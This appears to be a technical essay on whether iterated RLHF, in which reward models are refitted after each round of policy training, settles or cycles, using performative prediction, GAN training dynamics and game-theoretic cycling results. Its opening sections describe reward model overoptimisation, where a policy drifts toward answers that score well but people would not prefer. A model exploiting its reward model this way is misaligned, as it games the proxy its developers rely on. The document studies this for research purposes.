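# Cycling and non-convergence in GANs and games as evidence about refitting reward models

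## Refit loops, sensitivity bounds and games between learners

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to those comparisons. The reward model then scores far more answers than anyone could read, and developers train the language model, called the policy, on those scores. The reward model only approximates people's judgements, so a policy under enough optimisation pressure drifts towards answers that score well but that people would not prefer. Developers commonly respond by collecting fresh comparisons on the policy's new answers, retraining the reward model on them, and training the policy again. Does this process settle if they repeat it each time the policy learns to exploit the reward model?

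Retraining settles when it reaches a point where another round changes nothing. Otherwise, the two models either cycle indefinitely or drift without limit. One well-known theoretical guarantee that retraining settles requires the policy's outputs to shift only a little when the reward model changes, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

### One round of the loop

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the procedure out as an algorithm. In each round, the current policy first produces two answers to each prompt and a labeller marks the better one. In their experiments the labeller is a model, the gold reward, which stands in for human judgement and is much larger than the reward models under study. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) credits this set-up to Gao and colleagues and explains that the gold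 model is larger because human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture, and the simulation needs to reproduce that mismatch.

Next comes the reward model R. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference. For a prompt x and answers y₀ and y₁,

P(y₀ beats y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts R until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would not change any prediction.

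Then the policy π trains against R. The quantity to raise, averaged over prompts and answers, is

R(x, y) − λ log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π₀ is the starting model. The second term averages out to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting one, and λ sets the price of moving. Wolf and colleagues use λ = 0.0001 unless they state otherwise.

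That last step makes a second round necessary. The reward model was trained on π₀'s answers, but the optimised policy gives different answers, and the reward model's scores for those are extrapolations. The result is overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. So the developers label the new policy's answers and refit the reward model. Repeated rounds of optimising, labelling and refitting make up a refit loop.

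Developers can train the new reward model on only the latest comparisons or on all comparisons so far, and they can restart the policy from π₀ each round or continue from the previous round's policy. These choices affect how well the theory fits.

### The sensitivity bound

The theory comes from work on models whose deployment changes the data they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The central object in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) is the distribution map, a function D that takes a model's parameters θ to the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. In a refit loop, θ holds the parameters of the reward model, and D(θ) is the distribution of labelled comparisons that developers would collect from a policy trained against that model.

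Each round of retraining deploys θₜ, collects data from D(θₜ), and sets θₜ₊₁ to the model that minimises the average loss on those data. The function G takes θₜ to θₜ₊₁. A stable point is a model with G(θ) = θ, so retraining on its own data leaves it unchanged.

Convergence alone does not show that a refit loop has reached a good model, since a stable point need not be the best model available. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, through a strength ε, and partly on a fixed feature, through a strength μ. The stable forecast parameter is μ/(1 − ε), while the one with the lowest loss is μ/(1 − 2ε). With both strengths at 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33. They also prove that every stable point lies near every optimum when the loss curves strongly enough.

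The map also has no memory. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) write in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. A refit loop fits that description if the policy restarts from π₀ every round. If the policy continues from its last state, its outputs depend on the whole series of earlier reward models, and the basic theory applies only loosely.

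The sensitivity bound limits how quickly the data can move:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of models θ and θ′.

W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the first distribution into the second. So ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the model.

Two constants describe the loss. It is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β per unit change in either the parameters or the data. It is γ-strongly convex if it curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola of curvature γ. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, combine all three into a single ratio,

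ρ = εβ/γ.

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem is that if ρ is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable point from any starting model.

The proof follows the gap between two models through one round. If θ and θ′ are a distance d apart, then by the sensitivity bound their data differ by at most εd. By smoothness, swapping one data set for the other changes the average gradient at any given point by at most βεd. The average gradient on the data from θ′ is zero at G(θ′), so on the data from θ the gradient there has size at most βεd. If a function has curvature at least γ, its minimum lies within g/γ of any point where its gradient has size g, so G(θ) lies within βεd/γ of G(θ′), which is ρd. If the parameters have to stay inside a fixed region, an inequality replaces the zero gradient and the argument still holds. Every round therefore multiplies the gap by at most ρ. If θ′ is the stable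 point, the distance to it after t rounds is at most ρᵗ times the starting distance. Ten rounds are guaranteed to shrink the distance about a thousandfold at ρ = 0.5, but only by about 40% at ρ = 0.95.

An example shows both sides of the threshold. Suppose the loss is squared error and the outcome is 1 + εθ when the forecast is θ. Then β equals γ, so ρ equals ε, and each retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. Starting from 0, the forecasts with ε = 0.5 are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and converge to 2. With ε = 1 they are 0, 1, 2, 3 and keep growing, because there is no stable point. With ε = 2 there is a stable point at −1, but the forecasts are 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and move away from it.

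None of the assumptions can be dropped, either. Perdomo and colleagues construct a failure for each one they drop, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) still gives the result in the same form, with convergence below 1 and possible divergence if any assumption fails.

### Two loops that never settle

In the first failure, the sensitivity bound holds but the loss has no curvature (γ = 0). Let the loss be βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome y be εθ. Once θ is in use, a candidate replacement φ has loss εβθφ. This is linear in φ, so the best φ is at an end of the interval: −1 if θ is positive and 1 if θ is negative. The loop therefore alternates between 1 and −1 forever unless it starts at the stable point, 0. This happens for any positive ε, however small, because even a slight slope puts the minimiser at an end.

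In the second failure, the loss is well-curved but there is no sensitivity bound. Let the loss be squared error again, with forecasts between 0 and 1, and let the outcome be 0 if the forecast exceeds 1/2 and 1 otherwise. A forecast of 0 leads to an outcome of 1, so the retrained forecast is 1. That leads to an outcome of 0, so the next forecast is 0 again, and the cycle repeats. No stable point exists. The loss is 1 in every round, the maximum possible, whereas keeping the forecast at 1/2 would give a loss of only 1/4. The theorem fails because the outcome jumps at 1/2. Moving the forecast from exactly 1/2 to slightly above it moves the whole distribution by a distance of 1, however small the change in forecast, and no finite ε allows that.

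The example resembles real cases, since decision-makers often act on a cut-off, as Farina and Perdomo point out. Public schools, for instance, offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, and in Wisconsin data the actual chance of graduating jumps at that point. Even when a stable model exists, finding one can be computationally intractable once ρ exceeds 1.

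### Where a refit loop stands

An optimiser picks the highest-scoring answer, so when two very different answers score almost the same, a slight change in the scores can swap one for the other and make the policy's outputs jump. The KL penalty makes the jump smaller. For a given prompt, the policy that exactly maximises the penalised reward gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(R(y)/λ). Adding 0.001 to one answer's score multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, when λ is 0.0001, but only by 1.01 when λ is 0.1. The size of the penalty therefore controls ε, and a very small penalty brings the map close to the threshold example. Real training stops well short of the exact optimum (Wolf and colleagues run 6,000 steps of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm per round), so actual jumps should be smaller than this arithmetic suggests, though only experiments can show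 how much smaller.

The curvature condition is also doubtful. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) summarizes the standard results as requiring sensitivity to be small relative to the curvature of the loss, but a neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) avoid this problem by treating the data as a response to the model's predictions. The loss then only has to be strongly convex in the predictions, as squared error is. The Bradley-Terry loss is more weakly curved, with curvature p(1 − p) in the score difference, where p is the predicted probability. This falls from 0.25 for an even pair to about 0.01 when the predicted probability is 99%.

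Their repair requires a different measure of the shift in the data. If the shift is still measured by the earth mover's distance, retraining can alternate between two models for ever, however small ε is, and Mofakhami and colleagues build a case in which it does. To restore convergence, they use the χ² divergence, which compares how likely each data point is under the two distributions and weights rare points heavily. This suits a case like their credit-scoring experiment, in which a rejected applicant's details are replaced by draws from the same pool as before. It is a poor fit for a strong policy, because an answer that the old policy gave once in a million tries and the new one gives half the time adds about 250,000 to the divergence on its own, and much of optimisation consists of finding such answers.

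So a refit loop with a strong optimiser probably falls outside the guarantee, but that doesn't show that it cycles. Many loops may converge without meeting the condition, although Perdomo and colleagues prove that no weaker version of it would guarantee convergence in every case. In their simulation of loan applicants who adjust their finances to improve how a classifier rates them, retraining converged when sensitivity was low enough and oscillated when it was high. Whether a given loop converges or oscillates depends on how its two halves respond to each other, a question that game theory studies more generally.

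### Games and generative adversarial networks

In a game, each player controls some of the variables and has a payoff that depends on all of them. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is the other's loss, and general-sum if there is no such restriction. A best response is an optimal choice against the other player's current choice. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone.

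A refit loop maps directly onto a two-player game. One player sets the reward model's parameters, and its payoff is how well the model predicts the labels. The other sets the policy's parameters, and its payoff is the policy's score minus the KL penalty. A round of the loop is one best response followed by another if both players train to completion, and a stable point is a Nash equilibrium. Partial training looks more like gradient descent-ascent, in which the players repeatedly take small steps in opposite directions on a single objective, each improving its own payoff. Strictly, that name applies only to zero-sum games, and the refit game is general-sum, because lowering the policy's score does not in itself raise the reward model's payoff.

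The generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a game of this kind between two neural networks. Goodfellow (2016), whose *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* is an early overview by one of the method's inventors, describes the parts. A generator G turns random numbers z into samples, typically images. A discriminator D receives a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the real data x and not from the generator. In the zero-sum version both share one objective,

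V = ½ E[log D(x)] + ½ E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

which the discriminator's updates raise and the generator's lower. The discriminator's best response has a closed form: at each point it outputs the density of real data divided by the sum of the real and generated densities. If both networks are flexible enough, the equilibrium is a generator that reproduces the real distribution and a discriminator that answers one half to everything.

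Practitioners usually change the generator's objective. When the discriminator confidently rejects a sample, V is nearly flat and gives the generator almost no gradient to follow, so they train the generator to increase log D(G(z)) instead. This makes the game general-sum. At each training step, both networks take one gradient step simultaneously.

Goodfellow compares the generator to a reinforcement learner. The generator produces an output and gets a score from a source that keeps changing in response to what the generator does. On that description, the discriminator is a reward model refit at every step. The match is imperfect. For example, a generator can follow the gradient of its score, while a policy receives only the number.

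GANs serve as evidence here because they are the most studied case of two networks trained against each other. There is much less evidence from refit loops themselves, since each round of a real one needs new human labels. Wolf and colleagues used simulated labels and small models, and ran four rounds per method, too few to reveal a five-round cycle. A GAN goes through thousands of updates on each side in a single run, and researchers have studied its dynamics in settings from toy problems solvable by hand to large image models. In his tutorial, Goodfellow called non-convergence the largest problem facing GANs in 2016, describing networks that moved from one kind of sample to another without reaching an equilibrium. He regarded it as a general difficulty with games that showed up in GANs.

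## Why gradient play circles in small games

A game between two numbers is enough to reproduce the non-convergence that Goodfellow described. One player chooses x, the other chooses y, and they share the objective

V(x, y) = xy.

The x player's steps lower V and the y player's steps raise it. The only Nash equilibrium is (0, 0). When y is 0, V is 0 for every x, so the x player gains nothing by moving, and likewise for the y player when x is 0. At every other point, at least one player can gain by moving.

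### Gradient steps on V = xy

The slope of V in x is y, and its slope in y is x. If both players follow their slopes continuously, then

dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x.

The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x), which is 0, so the players stay at whatever distance they started from. From (1, 0) they trace the circle x = cos t, y = sin t, which takes 2π (about 6.3) units of time to complete. They repeat this circle forever, even though each player always moves in the direction that improves its own payoff. Each number's rate of change depends only on the other number, so it contains no term that moves the number back towards zero.

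Real training takes steps of some finite size h. If both players move at once, x becomes x − hy and y becomes y + hx. The squared distance from the origin becomes (1 + h²)(x² + y²), so the distance grows by a factor of √(1 + h²) at every step. This happens because each step follows the tangent to the circle and so ends outside it. With h = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of 1.64 after 100 steps and about 145 after 1,000. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it. With h = 0.01, it takes 1,000 steps to cover the same time as 100 steps at h = 0.1, and the distance still grows by 5%.

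In a refit loop the two sides take turns, which corresponds to alternating steps: x moves first, and y then responds to the new x. Substituting the updates shows that x² + y² − hxy has the same value after every round. For h below 2, the points that share a value form an ellipse around the equilibrium, so play stays bounded but gets no closer to equilibrium over time. From (1, 0) with h = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium stays between 0.98 and 1.03. From h = 2 upwards the curve is no longer closed, and play diverges to infinity. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves that alternating play stays bounded and cycles in adversarial settings, and illustrates this with 125 rounds of the xy game at h = 1/2.

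A refit round also trains each side much further than one small step. Suppose x and y must lie between −1 and 1, and the players take turns jumping to their best responses. From (1, 1), x goes to −1, then y goes to −1, then x returns to 1, then y returns to 1. Play cycles through the four corners and never comes near the centre.

### A GAN with two parameters

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduce a GAN to something they can solve by hand. They call it the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point. The real data always equal 0, and the generator always outputs a single number θ. The discriminator gives a sample x the score ψx, where a positive score marks the sample as generated and 0 is undecided. The objective is

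L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0),

which the generator's steps lower and the discriminator's raise. The function f converts scores into payoffs, and f(t) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ) gives the original GAN objective. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, with the generator on the data and the discriminator flat. If f(t) = t, as in a popular variant called the Wasserstein GAN, L is simply ψθ, the xy game again. (The Wasserstein GAN also limits how steep the discriminator may be, but near the equilibrium that limit has no effect.)

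For a general f with a positive slope f′, continuous training follows

dθ/dt = −f′(θψ)ψ and dψ/dt = f′(θψ)θ.

Close to the equilibrium, f′(θψ) is nearly the constant f′(0), and the two equations become linear, with the matrix of coefficients

| | effect of θ | effect of ψ |
|---|---|---|
| on dθ/dt | 0 | −f′(0) |
| on dψ/dt | f′(0) | 0 |

The eigenvalues μ of this matrix satisfy μ² = −f′(0)², so they are ±f′(0)i. The real part of an eigenvalue measures how fast a disturbance grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part measures how fast it rotates. The real part here is zero, so a disturbance rotates without growing or shrinking. For the original objective, f′(0) is 1/2, so one lap takes about 4π, or 12.6, units of time.

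A zero real part doesn't rule out convergence, because the terms dropped from the linear version could still draw the players in slowly. Mescheder and colleagues show that this doesn't happen, because half the squared distance from the equilibrium, ½(θ² + ψ²), is conserved. It changes at the rate −θf′(θψ)ψ + ψf′(θψ)θ, which is zero everywhere, so every trajectory is a circle or part of one.

Discrete updates behave as they do in the xy game. With simultaneous steps, the eigenvalues of one update are 1 ± hf′(0)i, whose absolute value √(1 + h²f′(0)²) exceeds 1 for every step size. The distance from equilibrium also grows at every step from every starting point, by a factor of √(1 + h²f′(θψ)²). With alternating steps, n_g for the generator and n_d for the discriminator in each round, the eigenvalues depend on α = √(n_g n_d) · hf′(0). If α is at most 2, both have absolute value 1, and above 2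 one of them exceeds 1. Giving the discriminator five steps for each generator step therefore does not stop the rotation, and it lowers the largest step size that keeps α at or below 2 by a factor of √5. The eigenvalues do not rule out very slow convergence when α is below 2, but in simulations Mescheder and colleagues found stable cycles and no sign of convergence, and giving the two networks different step sizes did not help.

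Suppose the data is at 0, the generator's output is at 1, and the discriminator is flat. The discriminator learns to score points on the right as generated, so its slope rises, and that slope moves the generator left towards the data. The slope keeps rising as long as the generated samples are on the right, so it is steepest when the generator reaches the data, and the generator overshoots. The generated samples are then on the left, so the slope falls to zero and reverses, and the same thing happens from the other side.

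When the generator reaches the target at θ = 0, the discriminator's gradient is f′(0) · 0, so the discriminator keeps whatever slope it has at that moment. Real and generated samples sit at the same point, so comparing them gives no information about scores elsewhere. Reward models can have a similar gap. If developers refit one only on the latest policy's answers, and those answers are all alike, the comparisons barely constrain how the score changes in directions the policy has stopped exploring. The next round of optimisation can then follow whatever slope remains there.

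Whether training converges depends on the set-up. Under the changed generator objective that practitioners prefer, Mescheder and colleagues find that continuous training does converge, but extremely slowly. Training a Wasserstein discriminator to completion before each small generator step would also bring the generator to the equilibrium, because the generator then descends the function |θ|. But the best discriminator jumps from slope −1 to slope 1 as θ crosses zero, so a fixed number of discriminator steps cannot keep up with it near the equilibrium. That jump is the same kind of discontinuity as the cut-off that broke the sensitivity bound in the forecasting example.

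### Recurrence in zero-sum learning

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows that these circles appear across a large family of learning rules, not only with plain gradient steps on a very simple objective. Each player has a finite list of actions and plays a mixture of them. The player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far, and at every moment plays the mixture that maximises the total payoff minus a penalty. The penalty keeps the mixture from jumping straight to the current leader, the action with the highest total. This rule is called follow the regularised leader.

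If the penalty is negative entropy, each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its running total. A KL-penalised policy has the same form. If developers penalise each round's policy for moving away from the previous round's policy, an exactly optimised policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(R/λ) in every round and rescales. After several rounds, the exponent contains the sum of all the reward models so far. The policy therefore follows this learning rule in discrete steps, although the reward model is updated differently.

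The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players give every action some probability, and it assumes that learning runs in continuous time. Under those conditions, play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often, a property called recurrence in dynamical systems theory. The result still holds if the players use different penalties, or if either player's payoffs are rescaled by a positive factor or shifted by a constant. Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, is the easiest case to picture. If p and q are the players' probabilities of heads, the payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is the xy game with x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) compares the constant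 distance from equilibrium under gradient play in this game to the constant energy of a mass on a spring.

The proof relies on two facts, and each generalises a property of the xy game. One is that learning preserves volume. A player's mixture depends only on the differences between that player's running totals, so the proof tracks those differences. The rate at which player 1's differences change depends only on player 2's mixture, just as dx/dt depended only on y. When no coordinate affects its own rate of change, the flow preserves volume. A small ball of starting points may stretch and bend as it moves, but its volume stays the same, so its points cannot all converge to a single place.

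The other part of the argument shows that trajectories do not escape to infinity. Mertikopoulos and colleagues define G as the sum, over both players, of the best penalised total that any mixture could have earned so far minus the total that the equilibrium mixture would have earned. Each player's part of G changes at a rate equal to the player's current payoff minus what the equilibrium mixture would earn against the opponent's current play. The two current payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum. The equilibrium terms also cancel, because when every action has some probability at equilibrium, each player's equilibrium mixture earns the value of the game against anything the opponent does. G therefore stays constant, which limits how large the differences between the actions' total payoffs can become.

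Poincaré's recurrence theorem, proved in 1890, completes the argument. As the small ball moves with the flow, its copies at regular time intervals all have the same volume and lie in a bounded region, so two of them must overlap. Running the flow backwards from that overlap shows that some later copy also overlaps the original ball. Since this holds for balls of any size, almost every point keeps returning close to where it started.

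If no equilibrium uses every action, G falls as the probabilities of the unused actions approach zero. Play then circles among the remaining actions, unless the game has a single equilibrium in which each player uses one action. Recurrence is also weaker than a limit cycle, because each starting point has its own orbit, which doesn't attract nearby trajectories. A slight disturbance therefore moves play permanently to a different orbit.

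### Averages that settle while play does not

In the xy game, dy/dt = x, so the average of x over a circling run of length T is (y(T) − y(0))/T. On a circle of radius r, the numerator is at most 2r in absolute value, so the average tends to zero like 1/T while x keeps swinging between r and −r.

Similarly, in any zero-sum game with mixtures, the players' average mixtures approach equilibrium if both players' regrets shrink to zero. A player's regret is how much more per round the best fixed action, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Let ū be player 1's average payoff. Player 1's regret is the highest payoff any fixed action earns against player 2's average mixture, minus ū. Player 2's regret is ū minus the lowest payoff player 1's average mixture earns against any fixed action. The two regrets add up to the duality gap, which measures how much the players could gain by deviating from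 their average mixtures and is zero only at an equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that under their learning rule regret is at most Ω/t after time t, where Ω is the range of the penalty. For negative entropy over n actions, Ω is log n.

The calculation requires the payoff against an average mixture to equal the average of the payoffs. This holds for probabilities but not for neural network weights, so the equivalent in a refit loop would be a mixture of past policies, a remedy for which there is separate evidence. Averaging also depends on the update rule. In the xy game with simultaneous steps of 0.1 from (1, 0), the average of x over the first 1,000 steps is about −1.1, further from zero than the start, because the spiral's growth outweighs dividing by the number of steps. Alternating steps don't have this problem, and *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent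 in Bilinear Games* (2025) gives a 1/T convergence rate for the average of the iterates.

The guarantee that the averages converge also depends on the game staying the same. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) studies games whose payoffs vary periodically while the equilibrium stays fixed. Play is still recurrent, but the paper constructs simple cases in which the averages no longer converge to the equilibrium. This is a serious qualification for refit loops, where labellers and prompts change over time.

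### Fictitious play and Shapley's cycle

George Brown proposed a learning rule called fictitious play in 1951. In each round, each player best-responds to the average mix of the opponent's past moves. A reward model that developers refit on all past comparisons also draws on the full history, but the policy still trains against only the latest reward model.

Julia Robinson proved in the same year that fictitious play approaches equilibrium in zero-sum games. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives the general result: from any start, and however the players break ties, the frequencies of their past actions approach the set of equilibria, but need not approach any particular equilibrium. For example, if the row player's payoffs are 1, 0 and 1/4 in the top row and 0, 1 and 1/4 in the bottom row, any mixture that puts between 1/4 and 3/4 on the top row is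 an equilibrium choice for that player. Moon proves that in games like this, if the player starts with no history, the frequencies never settle on one of those mixtures.

Fictitious play can also converge extremely slowly. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the duality gap shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/2) over t rounds, which would mean 100 times as many rounds for each tenfold improvement. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a game with ten actions per player where the rate is only t^(−1/3), with no ties after the opening move. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then built a game with rate t^(−1/k) for every whole number k ≥ 2. With 20 actions the rate is t^(−1/4), so a tenfold improvement takes 10,000 times as many rounds. A guarantee of eventual convergence may therefore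 be of little use for a loop that runs for five or ten rounds.

Lloyd Shapley showed in the early 1960s that even the averages can cycle outside zero-sum games. In the usual version of his game, each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The row player earns 1 if the numbers match, and the column player earns 1 if its number is one ahead of the row player's, with 1 counting as one ahead of 3. Every other payoff is 0. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick each number a third of the time.

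Let both players open with 1, and let a player who faces a tie repeat the previous choice. The column player has seen only 1s, so it moves to 2. The row player stays at 1 until it has seen more 2s than 1s, and then moves to 2 as well. The column player waits until the row player's 2s outnumber its 1s, then moves to 3, and the chase continues:

| Rounds | Row player | Column player | Length of run | Who earns 1 |
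|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | row |
| 2–3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | column |
| 4–7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | row |
| 8–14 | 2 | 3 | 7 | column |
| 15–26 | 3 | 3 | 12 | row |
| 27–45 | 3 | 1 | 19 | column |
| 46–74 | 1 | 1 | 29 | row |
| 75–118 | 1 | 2 | 44 | column |
| 119–184 | 2 | 2 | 66 | row |

From the fifth run onwards, each run is 3 rounds longer than the previous run and the run three places back combined, so the ratio of each run's length to the previous one's approaches 1.466, the solution of s³ = s² + 1. However long the game has lasted, the latest completed run makes up about 32% of it, which is enough to keep shifting the averages. The column player has picked 2 in 8% of rounds by round 74 and in 63% by round 184. Over later laps, that share keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

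Play also cycles in zero-sum games, but the runs lengthen more slowly than in Shapley's game. In the rock-paper-scissors trajectory that Abernethy and colleagues build on, the players go through the three actions in runs of 3q + 5, 3q + 6 and 3q + 7 rounds, where q counts the laps. By the hundredth lap a run lasts about 300 rounds out of roughly 47,000, less than 1% of the history, so each new run has less effect on the average. In Shapley's game the runs grow by a constant factor, so they keep shifting the average.

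Leaving aside degenerate games with ties, this happens only when each player has at least three actions, since *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (2026) notes that fictitious play converges whenever one player has only two. In every round of the cycle, one player or the other earns 1, while their combined payoff at equilibrium is 2/3 per round. In the long run, each player's average stays between 0.41 and 0.59, above the equilibrium payoff of 1/3. Failing to converge therefore doesn't always mean performing badly. In the forecasting loop with a cut-off, the cycle produced the worst possible loss in every round, but here both players do better than at equilibrium.

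### Damping and step size in larger models

The exact circles depend on an exact balance. Suppose the eigenvalues near an equilibrium are −a ± bi, so that disturbances shrink at rate a while they rotate at rate b. Mescheder and colleagues show that simultaneous steps then converge only if

h < 2a / (a² + b²).

With a = b = 1, gradient play converges for any step size below 1. With b = 1 and a = 0.01, the limit drops to about 0.02, so steps of 0.1 spiral outwards even though the continuous version would settle. Weak damping is enough in theory, but it can require impractically small steps, and a refit round takes very large steps.

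Damping comes from curvature in a player's own payoff. The game xy has no such curvature, and the Dirac-GAN has none at equilibrium because its data lie at a single point. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that GAN training converges near equilibrium, for small enough steps, when the real and generated data both spread over the whole space. Images probably lie close to a lower-dimensional surface, and for such data Mescheder and colleagues expect values of *a* near zero. Penalising the discriminator's slope adds the missing damping, and extragradient steps stop the circling in another way. A refit loop has some curvature on both sides, from the KL penalty on the policy and from the Bradley-Terry loss on the reward model, but both can be very weak.

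The small games prove that two learners can each follow their own gradient correctly and still never settle, under several learning rules and even without noise, bugs or a shortage of data. We can't get the values of a and b for a policy and a reward model with billions of parameters from these games. A large system has many such pairs of eigenvalues at an equilibrium, some well damped and some barely damped, and a single pair that grows under the update is generally enough to keep the system from settling there.

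## Impossibility theorems and random games

The xy game and the Dirac-GAN have one parameter on each side and an exact balance between the two, so their cycles could be a special case. Several theorems cover much wider classes of games, and most of them show that no training method converges in every game of the class. A single game where a method fails to converge is enough to rule that method out, so the theorems give little evidence of how common such games are. That evidence comes mainly from simulations of learners in randomly generated games.

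### Learners that use only their own payoff

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning process uncoupled if each player's adjustments depend on everyone's current choices and that player's own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Gradient play and fictitious play are uncoupled. A refit loop is too, because the policy trains on the reward model's scores without using the reward model's loss, and the reward model trains on labelled answers without using the KL penalty coefficient λ.

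They prove that no uncoupled process reaches the Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with exactly one. The theorem covers smooth, continuous-time rules under which small disturbances at the equilibrium die out exponentially. It doesn't assume that players try to improve their payoffs, so giving each side a better objective would not avoid the result.

In their main example each player picks a point in a disc, and near the centre each wants to match twice the other player's choice. The only equilibrium is for both to pick the centre. Suppose some uncoupled rule reached the equilibrium in every game similar to this one. In one such game, player 2 has a different payoff and always wants a fixed point c. The equilibrium is then 2c for player 1 and c for player 2, so the rule has to bring player 1 to 2c whenever player 2 stays at c. Player 1's payoff is the same in both games, so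 its rule is too, and in the original game it must also head for twice the other player's position. The same goes for player 2. If x and y are the two positions along a line, the simplest rule of this kind is

dx/dt = 2y − x and dy/dt = 2x − y.

Adding the equations shows that x + y grows at a rate equal to its own size, so play leaves the equilibrium from almost every starting point. Hart and Mas-Colell show that every rule that works against the fixed opponents has an unstable direction in the original game. They show the same for a game with three players and two actions each.

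Some uncoupled processes do reach equilibrium in zero-sum games, where a player's own payoff reveals the other's, and in potential games, where a single function describes everyone's incentives, but the refit game is neither of these. Random experimentation also helps. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment and remember the last two periods can find an equilibrium in which each player sticks to a single action, whenever one exists. However, this is a search procedure, and the result doesn't guarantee that the search will be quick.

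The theorem rules out any recipe for refit loops that works for every pair of payoffs. A particular loop can still converge, and the theorem doesn't cover loops that jump to a new model each round, because it assumes continuous time.

### Gradient methods with nowhere to settle

If a single loss is smooth and rises to infinity in every direction, then under mild conditions gradient descent with small enough steps converges to a critical point, where the gradient is zero. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, shows that this guarantee fails with two losses. He calls an algorithm reasonable if it stops only where every player's gradient is zero and almost never ends at a strict maximum, a point from which any small move lowers both players' losses. He constructs a game in which both losses rise to infinity in every direction, but the only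 critical point is a strict maximum. In that game, a reasonable algorithm must either cycle forever or diverge to infinite loss.

A second game of his, which is zero-sum, is simple enough to follow by hand. Player x lowers and player y raises

L = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4,

so dx/dt = x − y − x³ and dy/dt = x + y − y³. The squared distance from the origin, r², changes at the rate 2(r² − x⁴ − y⁴). This is positive whenever r is below 1 and negative whenever r is above √2. Every trajectory that doesn't start at the origin therefore ends up in the ring between those distances, which contains no critical point, and goes round it for ever. The circles of the xy game don't attract nearby trajectories, but this ring does, so a small disturbance won't end the cycling.

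Letcher proves that several methods designed to stop the circling in the xy game, including extragradient, almost surely fail to converge in this second game when their steps are small. All 1,000 simulated runs of the first game cycled. Adding a good solution to a game doesn't guarantee that training will reach it, because the region of starting points that lead to it can be arbitrarily small. It also follows that no single quantity falls at every step in these games the way the loss does in ordinary training.

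A refit loop plausibly counts as reasonable in Letcher's sense, because it stops only when neither side would change. But nothing shows that its losses resemble his, and he leaves open whether such cycles occur in GANs or other large systems.

Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, show how small a change is enough to defeat a cure. They add a slight term to the xy game,

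V = xy + κ(y²/2 − y⁴/4),

where κ is small and positive. The squared distance from the origin now changes at the rate 2κ(y² − y⁴). On a circle of radius r, y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8, so growth and shrinkage cancel at r² = 4/3. Trajectories inside that circle spiral out to it and trajectories outside spiral in, however small κ is.

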